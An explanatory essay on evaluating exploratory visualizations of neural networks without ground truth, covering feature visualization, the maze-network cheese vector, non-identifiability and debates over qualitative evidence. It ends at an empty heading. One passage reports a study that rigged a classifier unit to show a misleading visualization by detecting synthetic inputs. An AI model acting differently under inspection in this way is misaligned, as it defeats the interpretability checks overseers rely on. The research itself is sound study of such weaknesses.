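# Judging exploratory visualizations of neural networks when there is no correct picture to compare them with

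## What is an exploratory visualization of a neural network, and what would count as success?

An exploratory visualization of a neural network is a picture a researcher makes of what happens inside the network to find something nobody has described yet. Such pictures belong mostly to mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes as reverse engineering, meaning trying to work out what computation a trained network runs.

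A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The weights are numbers, set during training and fixed afterwards, that determine how strongly each part of one layer affects the next. An activation is the number that a part of the network outputs for a given input, so activations vary with the input. A unit is one neuron or one channel, treated as a single thing to explain. In a network that processes images, a channel is a grid of activations produced by applying the same small filter at every position. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a wall here". Features and units don't correspond one to one. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and one hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have neurons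 by spreading each feature over many neurons.

A layer's activations form a point in a space with one dimension per activation. If a layer has two activations, that point can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper, but one layer of the maze-solving network described below has 32,768. A picture has two spatial dimensions, and colour adds perhaps three more (the amounts of red, green and blue). The researcher has to drop the remaining dimensions, compress them or spread them over many pictures, and each choice affects what a viewer can find.

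### The main kinds of picture

A feature visualization is a synthetic image optimized to activate a unit strongly. An algorithm starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation. An exemplar is a real input from a dataset that activates the unit strongly, and researchers usually look at the few that activate it most. Each can help correct a misreading of the other. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, a simple optimized image suggested that one neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of optimized images, together with exemplars that included a spoon with the colour and texture of fur, suggested that it responded to fur instead.

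A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of one input that are said to matter for the network's output. A feature visualization is instead supposed to show what a unit responds to in general.

A projection is a two- or three-dimensional drawing of high-dimensional points. *Activation Space Viewer*, a personal web page, draws 5,120-dimensional activations from the language model Qwen3-32B as dots on a plane. One of its methods is principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which the points spread out most. Lekschas notes in *Say 👋 to dtour*, an introduction to a tool for moving between projections, that some methods hide everything at right angles to the chosen view, while others flatten the whole shape and can mix real structure with artifacts of the layout.

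A coloured activation map keeps a layer's image-like layout and gives each position a colour that depends on many channels. A graph of interacting features has a node for each feature and an arrow wherever one feature contributes to another, so it shows steps of a computation rather than the state of one layer.

### Looking for a hypothesis and testing one

*Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) defines exploratory research as work that has no set hypothesis and aims to discover questions, whereas confirmatory research tests a hypothesis. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), most explainable-AI studies look at users who explore data without a concrete hypothesis, and much less is known about users who want to check one.

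A picture can be exploratory as long as nobody treats its output as a finding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes the same view of probes, which are small models trained to read a property off a network's activations. It recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the activations and observing what the network does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes HYVE, an automated system that also separates generating hypotheses from testing them. HYVE observes a component, proposes a claim about its role, and writes down which results would support or refute the claim before running the test. If the claim is refuted, the next hypothesis must take that into account.

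Exploratory visualizations would be easier to test if researchers had ground truth, meaning an independently known correct answer about what the network computes. They mostly don't, because nobody has yet worked out the answer by other means. But they can often still compare the new picture with a reference visualization. If ground truth does exist, the reference can be a correct picture. It can also be a simple alternative, such as a plain display of each channel, to check whether the new method adds anything. A third option is a null picture, made by applying the same procedure to a randomized network or to data without the claimed structure. If the null picture looks just as meaningful, the pattern in the original is not evidence that the network learned anything.

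### Faithful, readable, useful

An exploratory visualization can succeed in three ways. The picture can be faithful, meaning that its visible patterns correspond to what the network does. It can be readable, meaning that viewers draw the same, correct conclusions from it. And the project it is part of can lead to knowledge that holds up. One kind of success doesn't guarantee the others, since a picture may be faithful and readable but show only what everybody already knew, or be misleading but prompt a guess that a later experiment confirms.

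Feature visualization without constraints can produce a picture that is faithful but unreadable. The Distill article reports that plain optimization produces an image full of noise and meaningless fine patterns that the network nevertheless responds to strongly. The image is faithful in the narrow sense that it activates the unit, but a viewer learns almost nothing from it about which photographs would do the same. Researchers therefore add constraints that make the image look more natural. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, a critical account of the method, describes much of this work as repeated tweaking for human intelligibility. This makes the image less faithful. The Distill article acknowledges that, with the strongest constraints, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the model of natural images that supplied the constraint.

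A feature visualization can be readable but false. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) wired a unit into an image classifier so that it responded to feathers in natural images while its feature visualization showed a donut. A small detector inside the circuit distinguishes natural images from synthetic ones and switches the unit's behaviour. When they scrambled the visualizations of the whole last layer this way, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

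Visualizations can mislead even without sabotage. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined neurons in BERT, an early language model. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 strongly suggested that it encoded something about song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the ones that most activated it had nothing to do with song titles. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) summarizes the earlier paper as finding an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. The sentences in such a display are all genuine, but a reasonable viewer who sees only one dataset would draw a false conclusion from them.

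Many projects stop before addressing any of these questions. Davis (2025), in *Visualizing Interpretability*, designed a prototype for displaying activations after one interview and a survey with two responses, and left validation for later. That is a normal stage for a design project, but it provides no evidence yet that the pictures are faithful or readable.

### The ndisp project and the missing cheese

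Tristan Trim, then a student at the University of Victoria in Canada, started ndisp (from "n-dimensional interactive scatter plot") to let people explore activations by eye. He tried his tools on a network that moves a mouse through a maze towards cheese. Other researchers had trained the network on mazes in which the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes finds it and sometimes heads for the corner anyway.

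The choice of network matters because an earlier team had already found a representation of the cheese inside it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it, and called the difference the cheese vector. The team's first online account, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, gives a toy example in which a layer outputs (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so the cheese vector is (1, 1). The real vector has 32,768 entries and comes from about halfway through the network.

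They computed the vector with the mouse on its starting square, then subtracted it from the activations wherever the mouse went. Over 100 mazes, this made the network much less likely to choose the path to the cheese. Adding the vector did not have the opposite effect. To test whether any disturbance would make the mouse ignore the cheese, the team added random numbers of similar size, but these made its behaviour incoherent rather than indifferent to cheese. This control serves the same purpose for an intervention as a null picture does for a visualization.

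In the exploratory part of this work, Peli Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was. The team picked out by eye 11 of the layer's 128 channels that seemed to track the cheese. They then tested the idea by replacing the activations of those 11 channels with activations from another maze, and checked the network's most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. That move changed in 40% of cases across 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting one activation in channel 55 to a large positive value often drew the mouse to the matching spot in the maze.

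So an observation made by eye passed a test that it could have failed. The account was still incomplete. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information. Moving the cheese itself also steered the mouse better than any edit did, and Mini and colleagues took this as a sign that they had missed some of the circuits. The procedure had a flaw too. According to the online account, Alex Turner, who supervised the project, tried the channel 55 edit before writing down a prediction. The general idea has since caught on. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* calls adding a vector to a network's activations the typical approach to steering, and says that it works when the concept lies along a straight line in the network's representations.

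Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took the opposite approach to the same network and tried to make its activations visible all at once. They compare the idea to block printing, where each block prints one colour and a viewer who sees the blocks separately struggles to recognize things that are obvious in the finished print. The first layer of the maze network has the equivalent of 64 blocks. Their program PixCol treats each position in the layer as a point with 64 coordinates, groups similar points with a clustering algorithm, and lets the user choose a colour and a label for each group. A second program, NDSP, shows the points as a rotating scatter plot so the user can correct the groups by hand.

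PixCol displays an earlier layer or the input beside the map being coloured. Trim and Grayston call this the "reference layer". It helps the user name the groups, but it is not a reference visualization in any of the senses above. Neither are the maze images that they use as "ground truth" elsewhere in the paper. Those images show the actual maze, but not what the network computes from it.

The method did well on the first layer. Grayston had looked at channels one by one and found none that obviously lit up around the mouse or the cheese, but the coloured map separated mouse, cheese, straight paths and corners. It also split each type of corner into four groups, perhaps because a 3×3 filter meets a corner from four positions. At the layer with channel 55, one clustering algorithm put most of the map into a single group and each remaining pixel in its own group.

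Trim then built two colouring tools that don't need clusters and described them in *N Dimensional Interactive Scatter Plot (ndisp)*. The first, rgb-projection, colours by direction. The user picks a pair of pixels, the program draws a line through them in activation space, and every other pixel becomes more or less red depending on where it falls along that line. Green and blue work the same way. The second, the hyperbrush, colours by position. When the user paints a pixel, the colour spreads to all pixels whose activations are near that pixel's, wherever they are in the maze.

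As the images got clearer, Trim asked whether this was due to a better technique or to "wishful thinking". He thought it was harder to fool oneself with rgb-projection, because it colours every pixel at once. He considered the hyperbrush more flexible and precise. That seems right, but the hyperbrush's flexibility is also a danger, because a user can keep dabbing until the picture looks like a maze. Trim called the results too subjective to strongly support any specific conclusion.

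He also reported that the cheese vector "failed to appear", and thought his tools were probably at fault, though he allowed that the placement of the cheese in the one maze he examined might be to blame. But Mini and colleagues' cheese vector could not have appeared in a coloured map, because the vector is a difference between two runs of the network and the map draws only one. A distinct colour could have appeared at the position of the cheese, where channel 55 and the ten channels grouped with it are active. But these are only 11 of 128 channels, and a brush that measures distance across all 128 might well hide their signal. Colouring by those 11 alone would be an easy check, and a better one if Trim fixed beforehand what would count as the cheese appearing.

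Trim's group had tested readability by trying an early scatter plot on untrained users in a university course, and found that they could pick out patterns. University policy prevented the group from keeping the data, so nobody can check this result. The trial also did not include the colouring tools.

The project did produce a hypothesis, which Trim calls "melt fill". The network may spread the mouse's position through the corridors while melting away dead ends and other details that no longer matter. If so, the network might already have lost parts of the maze by the middle layers, which would explain why editing the cheese channels there steers the mouse less well than moving the cheese. The idea is interesting, but so far it rests largely on how the coloured maps look. The same maps left Trim unsure whether the network stores the position of the cheese at all, and without the earlier experiments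 a viewer could easily have decided that it doesn't.

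## Why is there no correct picture to compare with?

A researcher who visualizes a network's activations usually has no correct picture to compare the result with, for four reasons. Nobody yet knows what a correct picture would show, several incompatible pictures may fit the same network, what counts as a good picture depends on who is looking and why, and every picture involves choices that the network doesn't determine. Further research could solve the first problem, but the other three would remain.

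### Nobody knows the answer yet

There is no correct picture because nobody has a correct account of what the network's weights and activations do. The numbers themselves are available to anyone who has the network, so a plain display of channel 55 can be checked against them pixel by pixel. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) describe the same gap for saliency maps in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. Each method produces a different map for the same prediction, and nobody has a perfect set of importance scores that would show which method works best.

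Not knowing the answer in advance is normal in science, and it can be temporary. Researchers first guessed by eye what channel 55 in the maze network does, and experiments later supported the guess. Anyone who visualizes that layer today can check the picture against those experiments.

Because there is no correct picture, researchers have tried to score explanations with formulas. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) proposes four such metrics. Deletion, the best-known metric for saliency maps, masks the pixels that the map marks as most important and measures how steeply the network's confidence falls. But the masked pixels need some replacement value, and Gevaert and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the scores depend heavily on whether that value is zero or random noise, and on which pixels are masked first. Their own tests on eight datasets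 confirmed that different metrics seem to measure different things. So a metric needs its own justification, and there is no ground truth to check it against either.

### Several explanations can fit the same network

Even a researcher with unlimited time might not find a single answer. Statisticians call a model identifiable if observations can, in principle, single out one answer. Formally, each value of the model's parameters θ implies a probability distribution P(θ) over possible observations, and the model is identifiable if

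θ ≠ θ′ implies P(θ) ≠ P(θ′).

A model's parameters are identifiable only if different parameter values give different distributions of observable data. If someone weighs two bags together and writes down only the total, bags of 2 and 3 kilos give the same reading as bags of 1 and 4. Repeating the weighing will never reveal the individual weights, so they are non-identifiable.

Something similar can happen inside a network. For example, a hypothetical network has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. It should compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network has two pathways with two units each, and it outputs 1 if either pathway produces a 1.

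| x | y | Pathway A: "x or y" | Pathway A: "x and y" | Pathway B: "only x" | Pathway B: "only y" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pathway A produces a 1 when "x or y" is 1 and "x and y" is 0. Pathway B produces a 1 when either of its units is 1. The network still gets all four cases right if you cut out either pathway. A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to be responsible for some behaviour, and a common test is whether it reproduces that behaviour by itself. One researcher could publish A as the circuit and another could publish B, and both circuits would pass, although pictures of their units look nothing alike.

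This network is small enough to explain completely, and the complete answer is that it does both. An explanation of a large network has to leave things out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, but not a very useful one.

A single unit can be ambiguous too. Suppose a unit has two inputs, x and y, and outputs 0 when neither is on, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are. The unit appears to compute "x or y" in a picture that colours every activation above 0.25, but "x and y" if the threshold is 0.75.

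Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then tried every possible subnetwork. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, each with an average of about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that responded to interventions as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways of mapping them onto the network. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

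These counts probably overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and a working subnetwork may well still work with a superfluous connection added. Many readers won't care about such differences. However one counts, though, two different algorithms fitted one network equally well, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out. One could also decide that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different entities and make the same predictions.

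Recent work suggests that in language models, as in toy networks, different circuits can produce the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so the problem is worse for some behaviours than others.

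A researcher also can't safely borrow a reference picture from another network that behaves identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) covers 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. All 30 had learned to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and did so without errors. To find the smallest set of units that carried this information, the researchers replaced units' activations with those from a different input. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

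*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that non-identifiability is the root cause of many of the field's failures, including convincing explanations of randomized networks. It proposes that researchers specify which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed explanations has the lowest error. On this view, a network has no single correct explanation, even if one explanation is best for a fully specified task.

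In the maze experiments, the change in the mouse's move after someone replaces the activations of 11 channels is identifiable, because the network and the intervention are both fixed. The claim that the network represents the cheese in those channels is stronger, and other channels might do the same job. Méloux and colleagues make this distinction for causal experiments in general. It also applies to pictures, since a display of activations can be exactly right even when the mechanism a viewer infers from it is only one of several that fit.

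### Quality depends on the viewer and the task

Choosing the question also means deciding who is asking it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, so it can't be measured without deciding who that human is. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that evaluation relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of testing.

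At the most demanding level, people use the visualization to do the real task. If it is meant to help them correct the outlines that software has drawn around structures in microscope images, the test measures how well they correct those outlines. At the middle level, people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation and an input, whether or not that output is right. The least demanding level uses a formula instead of people, such as a count of the features a model uses, with fewer counted as better. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this works best once human experiments have validated the formula.

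Exploratory pictures are hard to evaluate at the top level because their real task is to discover something, and nobody can write a test for a discovery that hasn't been made. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge a similar difficulty when the goal is scientific understanding, since there is no complete way of stating what knowledge is. A researcher can still use the simplified tasks, or give viewers a network with a known property and see whether they find it.

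Viewers also differ in expertise and in how much time they have. A doctor making a decision at a patient's bedside needs an explanation they can grasp quickly, while a scientist may spend hours or days on a model's outputs. With the maze network, a coloured map may be best for somebody who wants a rough idea of what a layer does, while a plain display of channel 55 may be best for somebody who wants to steer the mouse. So no picture is best for everybody. This is a milder obstacle than non-identifiability, though, because a researcher who names the viewer and the task can still find out which of two pictures works better.

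### Every picture already contains choices

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues that a picture of a network has gone through two rounds of interpretation before anyone looks at it. One is dimensionality reduction, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two or three. This can't be neutral. On a flat sheet, at most three points can all be equally far from one another, while a space with 32,768 dimensions can hold 32,769 such points. A flat drawing of even four of them must put some pairs closer together than others, and the choice of pairs depends on the drawing method.

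Regularization, the constraints that researchers add to a feature visualization, forces the image to express a unit's response in terms of natural images, even if what the unit responds to doesn't correspond to anything in the world. Offert calls internal states with no such counterpart "non-concepts", which people can describe only in terms of other things.

Offert's example is open_nsfw, a classifier that Yahoo built to separate pornographic images from ones safe to view at work. Gabriel Goh generated images ranging from the most to the least pornographic by the network's standards, and the least pornographic were pastoral scenes with hills and streams. A landscape isn't the opposite of pornography, and it's not clear that anything is. Goh thought the most likely cause was the choice of harmless examples in the training data. Offert concludes that people introduce a human bias when they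 represent a non-concept by a positive concept, such as a landscape.

If Yahoo did train the classifier on landscapes, Goh's images revealed something true about it. But Goh's technique used a second network to make the images look natural, and that network may have added some of the scenery. Yahoo published the classifier without its training data, so a viewer can't easily tell which network the scenery came from. I think this uncertainty supports Offert's argument better than the bias does.

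Circuit graphs also involve choices, even though they don't have to look natural. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the example inputs with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. The level of detail matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components were consistent but overlapped heavily between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but not consistent.

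Offert recommends showing many images instead of a single one that stands for an internal state. The choices remain, but viewers can see what depends on them, as long as the researcher varies the choices and not just the images.

### What to measure without ground truth

Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose three properties for evaluating explanations. Generalizability is how well the knowledge in an explanation carries over to new cases. If the explanation is itself a simple model, its accuracy on new data can measure this. Fidelity is how faithful the explanation is to the system. For a saliency map, the usual test is a form of masking, such as deletion. Persuasibility is how well people understand the explanation and respond to it. Researchers measure it with user studies, or by comparing a heatmap with a box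 people drew around the object.

Fidelity is close to faithfulness, but persuasibility is broader than readability. It also covers satisfaction, and a false picture can be very satisfying.

Suppose a classifier recognizes boats mainly by the water around them. A faithful heatmap highlights the water, so it overlaps poorly with the boxes that people draw around boats, and viewers find it strange. The designer then adjusts the method until the heatmap highlights the hull, which improves the overlap and pleases viewers. But masking the water would cut the classifier's confidence from, say, 90% to 20%, while masking the hull would cut it only to 85%. The adjustment has raised persuasibility but lowered fidelity, because the designer optimized for viewers' expectations, which don't match how the network works. Yang and colleagues warn that pursuing human satisfaction can produce explanations that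 persuade users instead of interpreting the system.

There is some evidence that people can approve of an explanation without gaining understanding from it. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports a user study of a system for Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Explanations in all three formats, including the visual one, raised overall trust scores but not scores for understanding and predictability. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites findings that people often find a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Neither result measures fidelity or concerns exploratory pictures, but I expect the risk of misplaced approval to be greater with such pictures, since viewers have even less to check them against.

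Yang and colleagues suggest combining the three properties into one score, such as a weighted sum. This seems like a mistake for exploratory work, since an unfaithful picture could then score well by being very persuasive. It would be safer to require a minimum level of fidelity before asking viewers about a picture. Yang and colleagues also note that current evaluations favour explanations users find helpful, and so undervalue novel ones that don't match what users already know. Doctors who discard every explanation that conflicts with their training may miss something real about a new disease. But nobody has a reliable way to tell a novel explanation from a noisy one by looking at it.

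### What "interpretable" is supposed to mean

People who call a model or a picture interpretable may mean different things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found several aims behind the word: trust, causal knowledge, behaviour that carries over to new situations, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair decisions. He also separated transparency, which is about how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which extract information from a trained model and may not show how it works. Visualizations and saliency maps are post-hoc explanations.

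The aims of an explanation can conflict. Lipton discusses a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. An explanation that showed the model's rule would be faithful to the model and very useful to someone deciding whether to let it assign treatment, but it would mislead someone trying to learn what asthma does to the body. Lipton therefore asks for a specific definition behind every claim of interpretability and evidence that a post-hoc explanation achieves a stated objective.

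Ten years later there is still no agreed definition of interpretability. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) calls its formal conditions an open question. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) complain that existing definitions don't explain how to test for it. They start by comparing two routes, a comparison that also appears in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025). The first route is to run the model and translate its output into the user's terms. The second is to translate the input into the user's terms and let the user predict the output. If both routes always lead to the same result, the user can predict what the model will do.

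Nobody can check every case, because there are about 10^30 possible black-and-white images of just 10×10 pixels. Barbiero and colleagues also consider it necessary but not sufficient that a user can predict the model's outputs, because the user might do so without understanding how the model produces them. They add three conditions: the model should keep only the information that the task needs, its concepts should mean the same as the user's, and it should be a kind of model that the user can reason about.

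Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), think the field lacks evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods. They would judge work by the decisions it enables outside interpretability research. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) uses a broader definition that also includes whether the code is public and whether others could retrain the model.

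Most of these recent papers agree with Doshi-Velez and Kim that interpretability depends on the audience, and several treat it as a matter of degree. They agree less on what to measure, and exploratory pictures are a hard case for both of the more detailed proposals. Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work imperative even when it leads to no recommended action, but their criteria can't distinguish good exploratory work from bad. Barbiero and colleagues take the user's concepts as given, whereas an exploratory picture is often most valuable when it gives the user a new concept.

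## Can a striking pattern be evidence by itself?

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay that the AI company Anthropic published in March 2024, Olah and Jermyn argue that a sufficiently striking pattern can be rigorous evidence, even without a prior hypothesis or a quantitative measurement. Critics object that a wrong picture can feel just as convincing. A pattern can be too complex to be noise, but it may still come from something other than the network, and viewers can't rule that out unless they know how the picture was made.

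### Why look before measuring

Researchers in a mature field usually know which hypotheses are worth testing. An experiment on gravitational waves can test general relativity against one rival theory, because physicists can calculate a quantity for which the two predict different values. But a physicist in the 1800s who listed every explanation they could think of for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, so testing the list would not have found the right explanation. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability today is more like solar physics in the 1800s, since researchers still argue about whether it makes sense to think of a network in terms of features.

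A single number leaves out most of the information in the data it summarizes. Olah and Jermyn's example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but are easy to tell apart when plotted. One is a loose band of points along a rising line, another is a smooth curve, a third is a straight line with one stray point, and in the fourth all the points but one sit in a vertical column.

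Researchers still favour summary statistics, partly because nearly every field accepts a line plot, while displaying thousands of activations takes custom software. Olah and Jermyn compare such software to the glassware that many early chemists made for themselves. They also complain about papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some property, and then measure it very carefully, which doesn't help if the metric doesn't track the property.

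### The tanh penalty

Their example of a misleading metric comes from their own team's work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few features in a large learned set. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes active features. The usual penalty, L1, grows in proportion to a feature's activation, so it shrinks strong activations as well as weak ones and makes the reconstruction less accurate.

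In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and three colleagues describe a penalty of the form

(A/B) tanh(Bx)

where x is a feature's activation, A and B are constants, and tanh is a function that rises steeply at first and then levels off. The slope of the penalty, A(1 − tanh²(Bx)), determines how hard training pushes the activation down. If A and B are both 1, the slope is 0.99 at an activation of 0.1 but only 0.01 at an activation of 3, whereas an L1 penalty of the same strength has a slope of 1 at both. So the tanh penalty still switches off features that are barely active, but it leaves strong ones alone.

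Sparse autoencoders face a trade-off between using few features at a time and preserving the network's performance when their reconstructed activations replace the originals. The tanh penalty improved this trade-off, often by a wide margin, but it made the features much harder to interpret. Far more of them were active very often than with an L1 penalty, and the most frequent were active on over 10% of inputs. The team varied the parameters A and B over a wide range but couldn't fix the problem, so they set the idea aside.

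Four months later, Anthropic tested two other designs that reduce shrinkage and also produce more frequently active features. Researchers scored 100 features without knowing which autoencoder each one came from, and found no discernible difference from the standard design. They concluded that the tanh result "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least for large autoencoders with few features active at a time. But when they allowed 100 active features at a time, dozens of very frequent features looked largely uninterpretable. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that by January 2025 a tanh penalty was part of the team's standard recipe, alongside a different activation function and a second penalty.

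The case is good evidence that a metric can improve while the features become less useful to a person trying to understand them. It's weaker evidence that inspection gives the right verdict, because the team later became less sure of its own. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) lists subjective human scoring as a red flag when it is the main form of validation, and recommends automated tests registered in advance. But automated measures missed the problem here, and registering them in advance would not have changed that. Blind scoring seems better, since it keeps the human judgement but prevents the scorer from favouring one method.

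### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research. Their main safeguard is a criterion they call the signal of structure, which is any structure in a qualitative observation that "cannot be an artifact of measurement or have come from another source". Such structure must reflect something in the object of study, even if nobody understands it yet. They describe the criterion as an informal relative of statistical significance. Unlike a significance test, which compares a hypothesis chosen in advance with a null hypothesis, it applies to patterns nobody predicted. The observer rejects noise as an explanation because the pattern is far too complex.

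Olah and Jermyn's first example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under the microscope. A lens flare can distort an image, but it can't produce rows of compartments, and the compartments are too orderly to be noise. They add that the observation would stand even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never reported them. They are right, because choosing a specimen can't create the cells in it. The argument wouldn't hold if Hooke had tried hundreds of lenses and kept the one that showed cells. People who visualize networks often choose their visualization method, which is the equivalent of the lens, as well as what they look at.

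Olah and Jermyn's strongest example from inside a network may be the weights between curve detectors, units that respond to curves, in the image classifier InceptionV1. The weights are stored numbers, so a researcher can display them without an input image or an optimization algorithm. That leaves few possible sources for the pattern other than the network itself, although someone still chose which units to show and how to arrange them. Olah and Jermyn say that people could argue about what the pattern means, but that something is clearly there.

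Olah and Jermyn make an exception for saliency maps. Some methods produce striking heatmaps whose structure comes mostly from the input image, and these can look much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. When a picture depends on both a network and an input, they want researchers to consider each as a source of the structure, along with any less interesting explanation, before treating a striking pattern as evidence.

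This exception matters more than its place in the essay suggests, because complexity only rules out noise. A viewer who sees that a picture is complex still can't tell by looking where the complexity came from. Suppose a saliency method would draw a cat's outline for half of all cat photos even if the network had learned nothing about cats. The outline is then at most 1/0.5 = 2 times as likely to appear if the network did learn about cats, so seeing it can at most double the odds that it did, even though pure noise would almost never draw a cat.

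### Intuition and falsifiable claims

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that an evocative graphic can make viewers feel strongly that they understand it, whether or not it is faithful. They also argue that researchers can see what they already believe in such a graphic, as in a Rorschach test. They recommend being more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels.

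Intuitions about high-dimensional spaces are especially unreliable. Nearly all points of a high-dimensional bell curve lie in a thin shell far from the centre, even though most values in a one-dimensional bell curve lie near it. The maze network's layer, for example, has 32,768 activations. In a bell curve with that many dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the typical distance from the centre is √32,768 ≈ 181, and almost every point's distance is within 3 of that.

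The same geometry can make a feature visualization misleading. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from Huszár, in which a neuron responds to random noise that looks like television static. The most probable noise image is the plain grey one at the centre of the distribution. An algorithm that searches for the neuron's ideal input may therefore return a grey square, which looks nothing like the noise the neuron responds to.

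A pattern can also be real but unimportant. Some neurons are class-selective: they respond much more strongly to some categories of image than to others. This makes them easy to describe, and researchers have used them to explain how networks work. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity and found that this mostly didn't hurt performance and sometimes improved it. This is a stronger objection to relying on striking patterns than the grey square, because class selectivity is a real property of the networks rather than an artifact.

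Leavitt and Morcos want hypotheses about what the network does, and they show how to build one in steps. The claim that selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function is untestable, because it's unclear what it rules out. The claim that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since they might exist without mattering to the network's function. A better hypothesis predicts that removing them lowers accuracy. The strongest version predicts that removing curve-selective neurons lowers accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity, and it includes a comparison with removing a direction spread across many neurons.

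Trim's "melt fill" idea, that the maze network discards dead ends, is still fairly weak because it only predicts what the coloured maps should show. A stronger version would predict that replacing a dead end's activations with those from an open corridor changes the mouse's move when done in an early layer but not in a later one.

Recent papers take both sides. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a sceptical reader of a single qualitative claim can't tell a researcher who found the mechanism from one who fitted a story to noise. It rejects feature visualization as a success criterion because the result isn't falsifiable. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) warns about cherry-picking because many findings rest on a few examples or qualitative assessment. On the other side, *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) calls exploratory science vital when a new system can't be explained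 intuitively. Méloux and colleagues want much stricter statistics in interpretability but exempt work meant to generate hypotheses.

These positions are closer than they sound. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step and accept that a picture may inspire a hypothesis that other methods then test. Olah and Jermyn say that quantitative research is fine when appropriate. They disagree about whether a picture can establish anything before such a test. The answer depends on how completely a researcher can list the other things that could have produced the pattern.

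### Where DeepDream's animals come from

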